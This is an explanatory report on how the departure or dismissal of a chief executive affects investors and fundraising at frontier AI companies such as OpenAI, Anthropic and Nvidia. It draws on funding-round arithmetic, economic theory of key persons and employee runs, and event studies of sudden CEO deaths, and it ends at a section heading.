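# Key-person dependence in frontier AI companies: how the departure or removal of a chief executive affects investors and fundraising

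## Key persons, and how AI companies raise money

A company has key-person dependence if its value or its ability to raise money would fall sharply if one particular person left. Banks and insurers have long worried about this in small firms, where the owner may be the only one who knows the customers. It is now also a concern at frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the most capable level or are funded by investors to do so. Founders still run the best-known of these companies. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies have raised outside money on a scale with few precedents, so it matters a good deal whether investors would keep funding them without Altman and Amodei.

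Nobody can directly observe how much a company depends on its chief executive, because nobody sees the same company with and without that person at the same moment. A chief executive's departure can lower the share price for several reasons. The company loses whatever the person contributed, and colleagues may leave too. Investors may also learn something bad, for instance that the directors had found a problem, or that the person who knew the business best no longer wanted to stay. Only the lost contribution is dependence in the strict sense, though it is less clear whether to count the loss of staff who quit out of loyalty to the chief executive.

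### How chief executives go

The effect on investors depends partly on how the chief executive leaves. When a chief executive resigns, investors wonder what prompted the decision and its timing, which the executive chose. When the board dismisses a chief executive at a time of its choosing, investors also learn how the directors judged the person, and the decision may bring the board into conflict with staff and shareholders who disagree. Death or sudden illness usually reveals little about how the business is doing, so these cases come closest to isolating the effect of losing the person. When a competitor hires the executive away, the company's loss also strengthens a rival, which often gains part of the team as well. In AI, this sometimes happens through a license-and-hire deal, in which a larger company hires a start-up's founders and staff and pays to license its technology, without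 buying the company.

Some departures are hard to classify as either resignations or removals. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia, which designs the chips used by much of the AI industry, announced that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive with immediate effect. Nvidia's statement, *NVIDIA Announces CEO Transition* (2026), gave no reason. But the resignation followed a week of press reports about Huang's private life and a board investigation, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), and the Financial Times had reported that the directors were considering removing him. Recording the case only as a resignation would leave out the pressure behind it.

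### Who can remove a chief executive

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them with or without a stated reason. A contract may entitle the executive to severance pay but seldom to the job. Shareholders who want a chief executive gone must persuade the directors or vote in new ones. The board also has to find the replacement. Nvidia's board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, appointed its first chair, and opened a search among internal and external candidates. It had no formal succession plan, Inquisitr reported.

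Most large American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where directors have two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the chief executive personally or to prospective investors. Courts rarely overturn decisions that directors make honestly and on good information. A board can therefore lawfully dismiss a chief executive whom most investors want to keep, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023 before reinstating him within days.

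OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens what directors must consider. Anthropic explained in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing on the stock exchange, that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors, while a special share gives the founders just over half the votes on most other matters. Investors in such a company can't assume that the board will keep a key person just because the share price would fall if that person left.

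### Selling shares, with an example

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. It raises money mainly through funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors. A tender offer looks similar from outside, but it is an organised purchase of existing shares, usually from employees, and the money goes to the sellers, not the company.

Suppose a company has 80 million shares and agrees with investors that it is worth $800 million before they invest. This pre-money valuation makes each share worth $10. The investors pay $200 million for 20 million new shares. The company now has 100 million shares and $200 million more in cash, so its post-money valuation is $1 billion and the new investors own 20% of the company. If a fund then buys 5 million shares from employees at the same $10, the employees receive $50 million and the company's cash balance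 doesn't change.

If the chief executive leaves a week before the round closes, and investors cut the pre-money valuation to $600 million, or $7.50 a share, the company can still raise its $200 million. But it must sell 25% of itself instead of 20%, which dilutes the earlier shareholders more. Employees who sell 5 million shares get $37.5 million instead of $50 million. Because the industry pays people heavily in shares, rivals may find it easier to hire disappointed employees. The company is worst off if investors won't buy at any price, because it may already have promised to spend the $200 million.

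Press reports often omit whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the $183 billion valuation was post-money, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, so investors valued the existing business at $170 billion and bought about 7% of the company. Both figures somewhat overstate the company's value because they apply the price of the newest shares to every share, and the newest shares usually carry rights that the older ones lack.

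A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), can combine both kinds of sale. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, in an offering that raised more than $81.3 billion. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), the company sold over 956 million new shares for around $79.4 billion, while existing holders sold some 23 million shares and received the rest of the money.

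### Why AI companies keep returning to investors

Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and closed a $65 billion round just before filing a draft prospectus in June 2026, as Wealth Professional reported in *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. It listed five months later. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. On 6 November investors wired it a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more expected, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought Musk's AI company xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, as Bloomberg Government reported in *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The banks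 running the sale later used an option to sell extra shares, which took the total to $85.7 billion. SpaceX also needs capital for rockets and satellites, so that sum only partly reflects the cost of AI.

The main cause is computing power. A company must secure chips and data centres before it can train a model or serve customers with it, and suppliers want commitments years ahead because they have to build the capacity. By July 2026, OpenAI had promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, according to a count from The Information cited by Deutscher. Its revenue in the third quarter was running at about $50 billion a year, so the commitments equalled about thirteen years of sales at that pace. Revenue had grown 77% in a year, and the company was plainly counting on more growth. The $11 billion that arrived in November is less than 2% of the commitments.

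Anthropic, by comparison, had ample cash when it went to the market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Outside banking, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year came mostly from revaluing convertible notes and similar liabilities, which used no cash. But Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The cash on hand and the proceeds of the listing together cover about a quarter of that, and the rest has to come from customers or more investors.

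The definition covers both a company's value and its ability to raise money, and a departure could affect one without the other. A company with $131 billion in the bank could lose its chief executive and a third of its value and still pay its suppliers while it looked for a successor. A company that needs a new funding round every few months might have to break contracts even if investors regarded a pause in funding as temporary. The payment schedule matters as much as the total. According to InterCapital's list, for example, Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers more than $100 billion over ten years from 2026, while its agreement with SpaceX runs to as much as $45 billion by May 2029.

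### Five signs of investor confidence

Outsiders can judge investors' confidence in a private company by who invests, how much, at what price and on what terms, and by whether the deal closes. Any one of these signs can mislead on its own.

Price is the most visible part of a funding round, and it changes for many reasons. In September 2026, investors were offering OpenAI a valuation of $1.2 trillion while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The company settled for $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026), which gives $1.4 trillion as the figure it first sought. The final valuation was therefore at least $150 billion below the asking price, even though Altman was chief executive throughout. A price cut after a chief executive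 leaves is weak evidence that the departure caused it, unless one knows what price ordinary negotiation would have produced.

The amount a company raises depends on how much it wants as well as how much investors will give. OpenAI's total had reached $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC figure cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is far less than March's $122 billion, but the difference alone is weak evidence that confidence collapsed. Unmet orders are a better measure of investor confidence when anyone discloses them. An early investor in Anthropic told the BBC that demand for the listing reached ten times the shares available, though an early investor has a financial incentive to overstate demand.

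Whether a deal closes is a cruder sign, but it is harder to misrepresent. Investors often agree a price weeks before they pay, and until then they can usually find a way to withdraw or ask for a discount. A departure in that interval is close to an experiment, because the same buyers have already agreed a price for the same shares. OpenAI had a tender offer pending when its board dismissed Altman, which is one reason the dismissal has drawn so much attention.

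Some buyers have motives besides the return on their shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices agreed to invest a combined $26 billion in Anthropic at the listing price. Google also sells Anthropic computing power, so part of its investment may come back as revenue, and it might keep investing through a change of leadership that would deter a pension fund. Existing shareholders also have a reason to keep investing, because a failed round would hurt the stake they already hold. Investment from new investors with no other tie to the company is therefore better evidence of how a leadership change has affected confidence.

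Deal terms are the sign of investors' doubts that outsiders see least. A nervous investor can ask for more protection instead of a lower price. In the worked example, the buyers could accept the original $800 million valuation but demand that, in any sale of the company, they receive twice their $200 million investment before anyone else is paid. They might also ask for a board seat, a veto over large decisions, or a key-person clause, which gives them rights if a named individual leaves. The headline valuation would stay the same, even though the company had accepted worse terms.

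### The missing daily price

For a listed company, researchers can run an event study, which compares the share's return on the day of the news with the return they would have expected without it. They can't do this for a private company, because its shares change hands only in occasional funding rounds and tender offers, often months apart, and its contracts usually restrict sales in between. If the chief executive leaves in March and the next round comes in September, the September price reflects the departure along with six months of revenue, product launches and changes in market sentiment. Prediction markets are one informal substitute. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came out before its listing, Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the company's value had dropped by about 4%. Such estimates are rough, and for most of these companies' history even they were unavailable.

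Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, and the first day showed how noisy a share price can be even when nobody has joined or left the management. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached $114.99 before falling to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

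The fall in Nvidia's shares due to Huang's resignation could also be put at about 4% or about three times that, depending on the period measured. The shares opened 12% to 14% lower on the day the company announced his resignation, but by midday they were down only about 4%. Over the five sessions to 13 November they fell 12.75% while the main American indexes rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). That longer period includes the scandal as well as the exit, and the shares had already dropped from their October record amid wider doubts about AI valuations, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026).

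OpenAI lacks even this kind of disputed measurement because it is not yet publicly listed. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview reported in Estrada's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026), and the company now plans to list in 2027. Until then, investors will learn how a change in leadership has affected its value only when someone next buys its shares.

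## Why a company's value can rest on one person

A company doesn't own the people who know how to use its chips, patents and brand, and no contract can stop them from quitting. Economists call this the inalienability of human capital. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991; journal version 1994) works out what it means for investors.

In Hart and Moore's model, a founder has a profitable project but too little cash to start it. An investor supplies the rest in return for promised payments. The founder can quit at any time, and the worst consequence is losing the assets to the investor. The two then bargain, and the investor can either sell the assets or return them in exchange for new promises. Under the model's bargaining rules, the investor gets either what the assets would sell for without the founder or half of what the project would still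 earn with the founder, whichever is larger. The founder can't credibly promise to pay more than that, because quitting and renegotiating would leave the founder better off.

Suppose a project costs $60 million, will earn $100 million and has assets that would resell for $20 million. Once the money is spent, the founder can cut the repayment to $50 million by threatening to leave. The investor foresees this and won't advance more than $50 million, so a founder with less than $10 million of savings can't start the project, even though it would make a $40 million profit. The founder would gladly promise the investor $60 million of the earnings, but nobody could enforce that promise.

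Promises over a short period are easier to keep. In one of Hart and Moore's illustrations, a project earns 10 in each period and its assets have no resale value. The founder can credibly promise 8 out of the first 10, since the investor can seize that period's cash if the founder defaults. But a promise of 8 in each of two periods would fail, because the founder would quit at the start of the second and bargain the payment down to 5.

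Hart and Moore point out that "selling the assets" can also mean bringing in someone else to run them. The resale value is then what the replacement would earn from the assets, minus the replacement's pay. If that came to $60 million, the investor could safely advance the whole cost of the project. So the amount a company can raise depends on the ability of the next-best person as well as the founder's.

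Hart and Moore assume that everyone knows the returns in advance, that there is only one investor, and that the founder can earn nothing without these particular assets. The last assumption fits AI poorly, because a well-known AI founder can find other backers with other chips. In Hart and Moore's analysis, this reduces the investor's bargaining power. If the investor's share in the example fell from half to 30%, the founder could credibly promise only $30 million. Having many investors can instead strengthen their position. If there were too many to agree on new terms, a founder who quit would lose everything, and so could not credibly threaten to quit. Even then, a single buyer might purchase the assets and negotiate a new deal with the founder.

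### Making the founder replaceable

Hart and Moore's argument concerns lenders. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, extends it to shareholders, who are owed no fixed repayments. Finance theory had mostly treated a company as a set of projects and cash flows, without asking why the people running them belonged together. Rajan lists a 2000 paper by Luigi Zingales among the few exceptions. The question matters in practice. When Maurice Saatchi left the advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi in the 1990s, many key executives and some important clients left too, so shareholders still owned the company but had lost a sizeable part of what they had paid for.

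Rajan argues that a start-up has to do something unusual to be worth much, and that this makes a few people irreplaceable. Those people can then claim most of the profit, which discourages investors. The company therefore needs a second change, which Rajan calls standardization. The founder splits up the work that one person used to do, hires professional managers for finance and marketing, turns informal understandings with staff into written policies, and patents what used to be secret. The product stays distinctive, but each job becomes similar enough to jobs at other companies that an outsider could fill it.

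Rajan expresses this as a simple bargaining formula. Let γ be the fraction of the company's surplus that a replacement could produce. If shareholders and the chief executive split the rest equally, shareholders receive (1 + γ)/2 of the surplus and the chief executive receives (1 − γ)/2. Shareholders keep 95% of the surplus if a replacement could produce 90% of it, but 60% if a replacement could produce only 20%.

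Founders lose by this change, so they standardize less than their investors would like. They are persuaded to do it by the value of their own shares, which rises if future chief executives have less bargaining power. In Rajan's numerical example, the company raises the most outside money when the founder keeps 19% of the shares. A founder with a smaller stake has too little reason to become replaceable.

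There is some evidence that companies change in this way. Rajan cites a study of venture-backed start-ups by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg. In their early business plans, 46% of the companies named the expertise of managers or employees as something that set them apart. At or after their stock market listing, only 16% did. Rajan concludes that a firm relying mainly on its founder's talent and energy is unlikely to attract venture capital.

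Rajan's argument requires only that investors could replace the founder, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised enormous sums with founders still in charge, aren't necessarily counterexamples. If a chief executive left, the company would keep its trained models, computing contracts and paying customers, and investors may be relying on those. Rajan concedes a more serious difficulty, which is that the whole team can leave together even if each manager is replaceable individually. He expected this risk to grow as physical assets became less important. Frontier AI partly reverses that trend, because researchers who leave need a great deal of computing power to train a large model, although a rival can supply it.

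### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

A chief executive's importance can come from talent or from the way a young company works, but executives can also create it deliberately. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who spend shareholders' money on investments that are worth most under their own leadership. In the paper's example, a railroad executive upgrades the railroad when shareholders would be better off with a dividend, and the company then needs someone who is good at running railroads.

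A chief executive can gain from a project that loses money for shareholders if it makes the executive harder to replace. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under either the incumbent or a replacement. A project costs $10 million and adds $9 million under the incumbent but only $3 million under anyone else. The company is now worth $99 million with the incumbent and $93 million without. If the incumbent can bargain for half of that $6 million gap, they receive $3 million in extra pay and shareholders are left with $96 million. An incumbent who owns 5% of the shares loses $0.2 million on them, for a net gain of $2.8 million. The incumbent would have to own three-quarters of the company before the project stopped being profitable for them.

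Employees' loyalty to a manager can make that manager hard to replace. A manager may promise promotions or future pay informally, so employees rely on the manager's word rather than the company's. Some of them will leave when the manager does. Shleifer and Vishny mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the company's chief executive, departed. Ross was one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

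This also explains why a company's shares can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though dismissing the same executive would have hurt shareholders. After a death, the company probably keeps many of the executive's contracts and relationships and no longer has to pay the executive for them, whereas a dismissed executive can take them elsewhere. Share-price reactions to deaths may therefore understate how much value a company would lose if it dismissed its chief executive or a rival hired that person away.

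Shleifer and Vishny's account holds only if the money is hard to recover and directors can't judge the investment beforehand. It is weaker for founders with large stakes, and generous severance pay reduces managers' need to entrench themselves. Shleifer and Vishny also admit that their theory is hard to distinguish from a simpler one, in which managers choose projects because they enjoy them. According to *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment*, entrenchment may also benefit the company, because a manager who is hard to remove can believe a promise of pay years later, which lets the company defer more pay.

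### The departure discount

Whatever makes a chief executive important to a company, investors know that the person will leave oneday, so they should pay less for the shares. The departure discount is the amount by which this expectation already lowers the share price.

To calculate it, suppose the company's cash flow grows at a yearly rate g and investors discount future cash at rate r. Without key-person risk, the company is worth next year's cash flow divided by r − g. Now suppose the key person leaves at a yearly rate h, and the departure permanently cuts cash flow by a fraction L. The company's cash flow then has two parts:

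- The fraction 1 − L arrives whether or not the person stays, so it keeps its full value.
- The fraction L lasts only until the departure. Investors discount it at r − g + h, because each year there is a further chance h that it stops. It keeps (r − g)/(r − g + h) of its full value.

Adding the two and subtracting from 1 gives the discount:

discount = L × h / (h + r − g)

If L = 30%, h = 5% and r − g = 5%, the discount is 30% × 5/10, or 15%. A company that would be worth 100 with a chief executive who never left therefore trades at 85. When the chief executive leaves, it drops to 70, a fall of about 18%. Using that fall to measure the chief executive's value would understate the true 30% by about two-fifths, because the price already reflected half the loss.

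The more investors expect the departure, the worse this error becomes. The table keeps L at 30% and r − g at 5%.

| Yearly departure rate | Price before departure | Price after | Fall on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 70 | 26% |
| 5% | 85 | 70 | 18% |
| 20% | 76 | 70 | 8% |

Rumours can cause most of the loss before a departure is announced. If press reports raise the expected departure rate from 5% to 20%, the price falls from 85 to 76, and the announcement itself lowers it by only another 8%.

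One can also calculate the true loss from an observed fall f, as f(h + r − g)/(r − g + fh). If h and r − g are both 5%, a 10% fall implies that the person accounted for about 18% of the company's cash flow. But nobody observes h, and outsiders' guesses about it can easily differ by a factor of four.

Faster growth makes the discount larger and the fall on departure smaller. If r − g is 2% and h is still 5%, the discount rises to about 21% and the fall shrinks to 11%, because most of the company's value comes from years when the current chief executive will probably have left. This may be true of frontier AI companies, whose investors pay mainly for distant profits. If so, a modest drop in value on the day a founder left would be weak evidence that the founder hardly mattered.

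The formula fails if the loss is temporary. A 30% shortfall that lasts only three years, until a successor has settled in, reduces the company's value by about 4% when r − g is 5%. The formula also fails if the departure slows growth instead of cutting the level of cash flow. A rise in r − g from 5% to 7% would remove 29% of the value, even if next year's cash flow were unchanged. And a private company that needs money within months might not survive to collect its later cash flows, in which case L is close to 100%.

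### Three parts of a price reaction

The formula applies to a departure from which investors learn nothing new. The price reaction to a dismissal is the sum of three effects: the loss of the person, what investors learn from the reason for the dismissal, and the further departures they expect.

Here are three invented dismissals at a company whose shares trade at $100. The chief executive is equally valuable in each.

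| What investors learn | Loss of the person | News | Expected exits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive hid falling sales | −$10 | −$12 | −$3 | −$25 |
| The chief executive quarrelled with directors, and the staff are angry | −$10 | $0 | −$16 | −$26 |
| The board will cancel a wasteful project that the chief executive defended | −$10 | +$18 | −$3 | +$5 |

The first two reactions are almost the same size but have different causes. In the first, almost half of the fall reflects sales the company had already lost, which came to light when it dismissed the chief executive. Reinstating the person would not bring those sales back. In the second, most of the loss comes from the staff, and reinstatement could reverse nearly all of it.

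In the third case, the shares rise even though the company has lost someone worth $10 a share. The direction of the share price reaction therefore doesn't prove that a chief executive was useless or indispensable. A company can also gain from the departure itself, if the successor is better or costs much less.

An investor sees only the total. Separating the parts requires either cases where some of them are close to zero, which is why researchers study sudden deaths, or information about who left and what the board knew. The parts are also less distinct than they look in the table, because employees may quit over the bad news, and the same $3 could then belong in either column. The split works best when the reason for the departure becomes public at once. If the board gives no reason, investors have to guess, and the price may move again when they learn more.

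### Why one exit can bring others

The employee departures that may follow a chief executive's exit are the hardest part to predict, because each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025), in *Worker Runs*, study companies in which losing skilled employees worsens the prospects of those who stay, which can lead more of them to leave. The name recalls a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to.

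In a hypothetical company with 100 researchers, each earns a salary of $0.4 million and holds shares that they forfeit if they leave. The shares are worth $1.6 million per researcher if everybody stays, and proportionately less as colleagues leave. A rival offers each researcher $1.2 million. A researcher who expects everybody else to stay will turn the offer down, because salary and shares together are worth $2 million. If the same researcher expects everybody else to leave, the shares are nearly worthless and the offer beats the $0.4 million salary. Everybody staying and everybody leaving are both stable outcomes, since nobody gains by being the only one to act differently.

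The tipping point between everyone staying and everyone leaving comes when half the researchers stay. Staying is then worth $0.4 million plus $0.8 million, or $1.2 million, which equals the rival's offer. Everyone stays if people expect more than half to remain, and everyone leaves if they expect fewer. A chief executive's dismissal can therefore make everyone leave without changing anybody's pay or work, just by making researchers doubt that their colleagues will stay.

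A better outside offer raises the tipping point. At $1.6 million, researchers stay only if they expect at least 75% of their colleagues to stay. Above $2 million, leaving is the better choice whatever the others do, so the only stable outcome is a mass exit. An offer to hire the whole team also removes a reason to stay, because people who want to keep working together can do so elsewhere.

A pending share sale temporarily gives researchers more reason to stay. Suppose the rival is offering $1.6 million, and a quarter of each researcher's shares will become saleable next month. Buyers have agreed to pay the full price of $0.4 million for that quarter, provided at least 60% of the researchers are still there. The tipping point drops from 75% to about 67%, because part of the reward no longer depends on how many colleagues remain after the sale. If the buyers withdraw when the chief executive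 is dismissed, the tipping point returns to 75%, and the researchers have a direct financial reason to want the chief executive reinstated.

After the sale closes, the researchers have their cash, and each researcher's remaining shares are worth at most $1.2 million. Even if everybody stays, staying only matches the rival's $1.6 million. A company may therefore find it easier to keep its staff in the weeks before a tender offer than in the weeks after.

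Pay can also remove the tipping point. Hoffmann and Vladimirov's remedy is to combine fixed wages with pay that grows for the remaining workers when others leave, such as a bonus pool. In the example, the company could replace its $40 million of salaries with a $40 million pool for whoever remains. If half the researchers left, each of those remaining would get $0.8 million from the pool and still hold $0.8 million in shares. Staying would never be worth less than $1.6 million, so an offer of $1.2 million could no longer set off a run. But the company must have the $40 million, and researchers may doubt that it will if investors are leaving too.

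Ordinary shares are less reliable for keeping people. In *Financing Skilled Labor*, Vladimirov finds that paying people in shares makes one departure more likely to lead to others, because each worker depends on the others staying. Yet Hoffmann and Vladimirov count shares that vest over time among the forms of pay that retain people. Both findings can hold, because when people who leave forfeit their shares, everyone else owns a larger part of the company. This helps only if the company's value falls by a smaller proportion than its headcount. At a research company that loses its best people first, value probably falls by a larger proportion.

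Investors face a similar choice. If a company needs $10 billion to honour a computing contract, and ten funds have each pledged $1 billion, no fund wants to be the only one that pays. Doubts about a funding round also make employees more likely to leave, and their departures make investors more likely to withdraw.

The model predicts that either everyone leaves or no one does because it assumes all researchers are alike. In practice, some want to stay for the work or can't easily move, and others would leave for a small raise, so partial exits are common. The model also assumes that the rival can hire everyone. It fails altogether if the people who leave are easy to replace, because their colleagues then lose little when they go.

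### Why the threat of dismissal can be weak

Directors considering a dismissal have to weigh the gain from a better chief executive against the risk that staff will leave. Suppose a company is worth $60 billion under its present chief executive. Under a successor it would be worth $70 billion if the staff stayed and $10 billion if they left. Dismissal would raise the company's expected value only if the chance of a mass exit were below one in six. A chief executive who knows the board faces this risk can ignore much of its criticism.

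Employees can strengthen the chief executive's position by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did in a letter in November 2023. A public list of names also lets each employee see what the others intend, which matters because each one's decision depends on what the others do. The threat is believable if a rival has offered jobs to everyone who signs. Without such an offer, the directors may reasonably expect many of the signatories to stay.

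All of this assumes that directors want the highest price for the shares. Directors who put another purpose first might accept the $10 billion company, and their threat to dismiss the chief executive would then be credible even if every employee opposed them. They would still need enough money and staff to pursue that purpose.

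## What happens when chief executives and founders die, fall ill or are replaced

Companies often do badly after changing their chief executive, but this is weak evidence of how much the old one contributed. Boards tend to dismiss chief executives when profits are falling, and executives who see trouble coming look for other jobs, so many of these companies would have declined under anyone. A planned retirement, by contrast, can make even an outstanding chief executive look easy to replace, because the successor has had years to prepare and investors have long since adjusted the share price.

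To measure one person's contribution, researchers look for departures that nobody chose, such as deaths from plane crashes or heart attacks, because their timing is usually unrelated to the state of the business. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) checked this assumption for 152 sudden deaths at American companies. It excluded suicides, which trouble at the company might have caused, and found no sign that the shares had done badly in the two years before the deaths.

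Even when a chief executive dies suddenly, the change in the share price reflects how investors expect the successor to compare, along with the cost of the handover, any difference in pay and any further departures they expect. If the price doesn't move, the chief executive may have added little, or someone equally good may be available.

### How an event study works

An event study measures a share's abnormal return, the part of its movement that the market's movement doesn't explain:

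abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage by which the share price usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from ordinary trading before the event. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2016), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, used the period from 255 to 30 trading days before each death, so that any rumours shortly before the death would not affect the estimates.

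Suppose α is zero and β is 1.5. On the day a company announces its chief executive's death, the market rises 1% and the share falls 4%. The share would normally have risen 1.5%, so its abnormal return is −5.5%. The next day the market falls 2% and the share falls 1% instead of the expected 3%, an abnormal return of +2%. Adding the two gives a cumulative abnormal return of −3.5%, or a loss of $350 million at a company worth $10 billion.

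A longer measurement window gives investors more time to absorb the news, but it also includes more unrelated events. *What death can tell* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2014) excluded every death that came within a day of other important company news, such as quarterly results or a merger.

Even so, a single case is hard to interpret. Jenter and colleagues found that in ordinary four-day periods shortly before the deaths in their sample, share prices fell by 6.1% or more relative to the market at a tenth of the companies and rose by 6.4% or more at another tenth. A 5% fall after one chief executive leaves could therefore easily be chance. Averaging over many deaths cancels out much of this random variation.

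### Sudden deaths at listed companies

Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985), in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*, studied 53 sudden executive deaths, including those of 33 chief executives, and found little systematic effect on average stock returns. But returns varied more than usual from company to company when the deaths became known, because investors reacted positively to some deaths and negatively to others.

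Nguyen and Nielsen found much the same in a later period. They began with 520 executives who died between 1991 and 2008 and kept the 149 who died suddenly, 81 of whom were chief executives. About half of the sudden deaths were from heart attacks. The average abnormal return over three days was −1.22%, with a margin of error from −2.63% to +0.19%, so the true average could be zero. Shares rose in 63 of the 149 cases.

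A rise in a company's value after its chief executive dies means that investors expect to do better under somebody else, even after the cost of the change. When Melvin Gordon, the chief executive of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll, died in January 2015, the company's value immediately rose 7%, or about $140 million, according to *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016). Jenter and colleagues point out that such a rise could never happen if every board already employed the best person it could get at a fair price.

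Share prices have reacted more strongly over time to the unexpected deaths of chief executives. Quigley and colleagues studied 240 such deaths between 1950 and 2009 and measured the abnormal return from the day of the event to three trading days later. The average size of that return, whether positive or negative, was 3.02% in the first twenty years, 5.22% in the next twenty and 7.89% in the last. The ordinary average, in which gains offset losses, stayed within 0.6% of zero in all three periods.

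Quigley and colleagues conclude that shareholders have come to see chief executives as more influential, for good or ill. But part of the increase in reactions to chief executives' deaths may reflect shares becoming more sensitive to company news in general. Reactions to the deaths of board chairs who were not chief executives also grew between the first two periods, from 2.44% to 4.38%, which suggests such a change. After 1990 the reaction to chairs' deaths levelled off, while the reaction to sudden deaths of chief executives kept growing. The later increase is therefore better evidence for their conclusion than the earlier one.

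### Which deaths hurt

Jenter and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on which companies lose and which gain. Their sudden deaths date from 1980 to 2012. Shares fell by an average of 1.72% on the day of the announcement, and by a statistically insignificant 1.02% over the four days around it. At a tenth of the companies they fell by at least 13%, and at another tenth they rose by at least 11%. These are the averages for particular groups:

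| Group | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Listed in the past six years | −4.0% |
| Listed for longer | +0.7% |

Shares fell by an average of 1.03% when a founder chief executive died and 1.01% when any other chief executive died. The founder average combines young founders, whose companies lost considerable value, with old founders, whose companies gained even more. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control and are harder to remove, which lets good founders do more for their companies but also keeps bad ones in place longer.

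According to Nguyen and Nielsen's summary, a 1985 study by Johnson and colleagues found that shares rose 3.5% when a founder died and fell 1.16% when another chief executive did. The study included fewer than twenty founders, so a few who had stayed too long could have produced the rise, and the result is weak evidence that founders in general are a burden on their companies.

Small companies lose more, perhaps because the chief executive is involved in more of the work and fewer colleagues could take over. Recently listed companies may have unusually good chief executives, whom boards find harder to match. Size and recent listing still mattered after Jenter and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics. But all the characteristics together explained less than 35% of the variation in returns, so they don't reliably predict how a company's shares will react.

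When a leader dies suddenly, investors seem to react partly to how much that person mattered to the company, not just to their fame. Jenter and colleagues followed the companies for several years after such deaths. Where shares had reacted worst, profitability fell over the next two years relative to similar companies, and where they had reacted best, it rose. Over three years, the companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, and those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. The difference in failure rates between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it is consistent with the results for profits.

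The fall in the share price when a chief executive dies may still understate the value the executive added, because the executive took part of that value as pay. Nguyen and Nielsen estimated how much more each executive would have earned than a typical replacement over the years the executive would probably have stayed. For every dollar of this extra pay, shareholders lost about 41 cents when the executive died. An executive who added $1.41 more than a replacement would therefore have kept $1 of it, or 71%. For chief executives alone the share was 65%, so the fall in the share price would reflect only about a third of the value lost.

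That correction assumes that unusually high pay is the executive's share of the value they create, and it is probably smaller at large companies. Jenter and colleagues had usable pay data for 48 of the sudden deaths they studied, and the yearly change in pay after the death averaged 0.05% of the company's market value. At a company worth a trillion dollars, shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss unless the chief executive was receiving enormous grants of shares.

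### When the chief executive is only away

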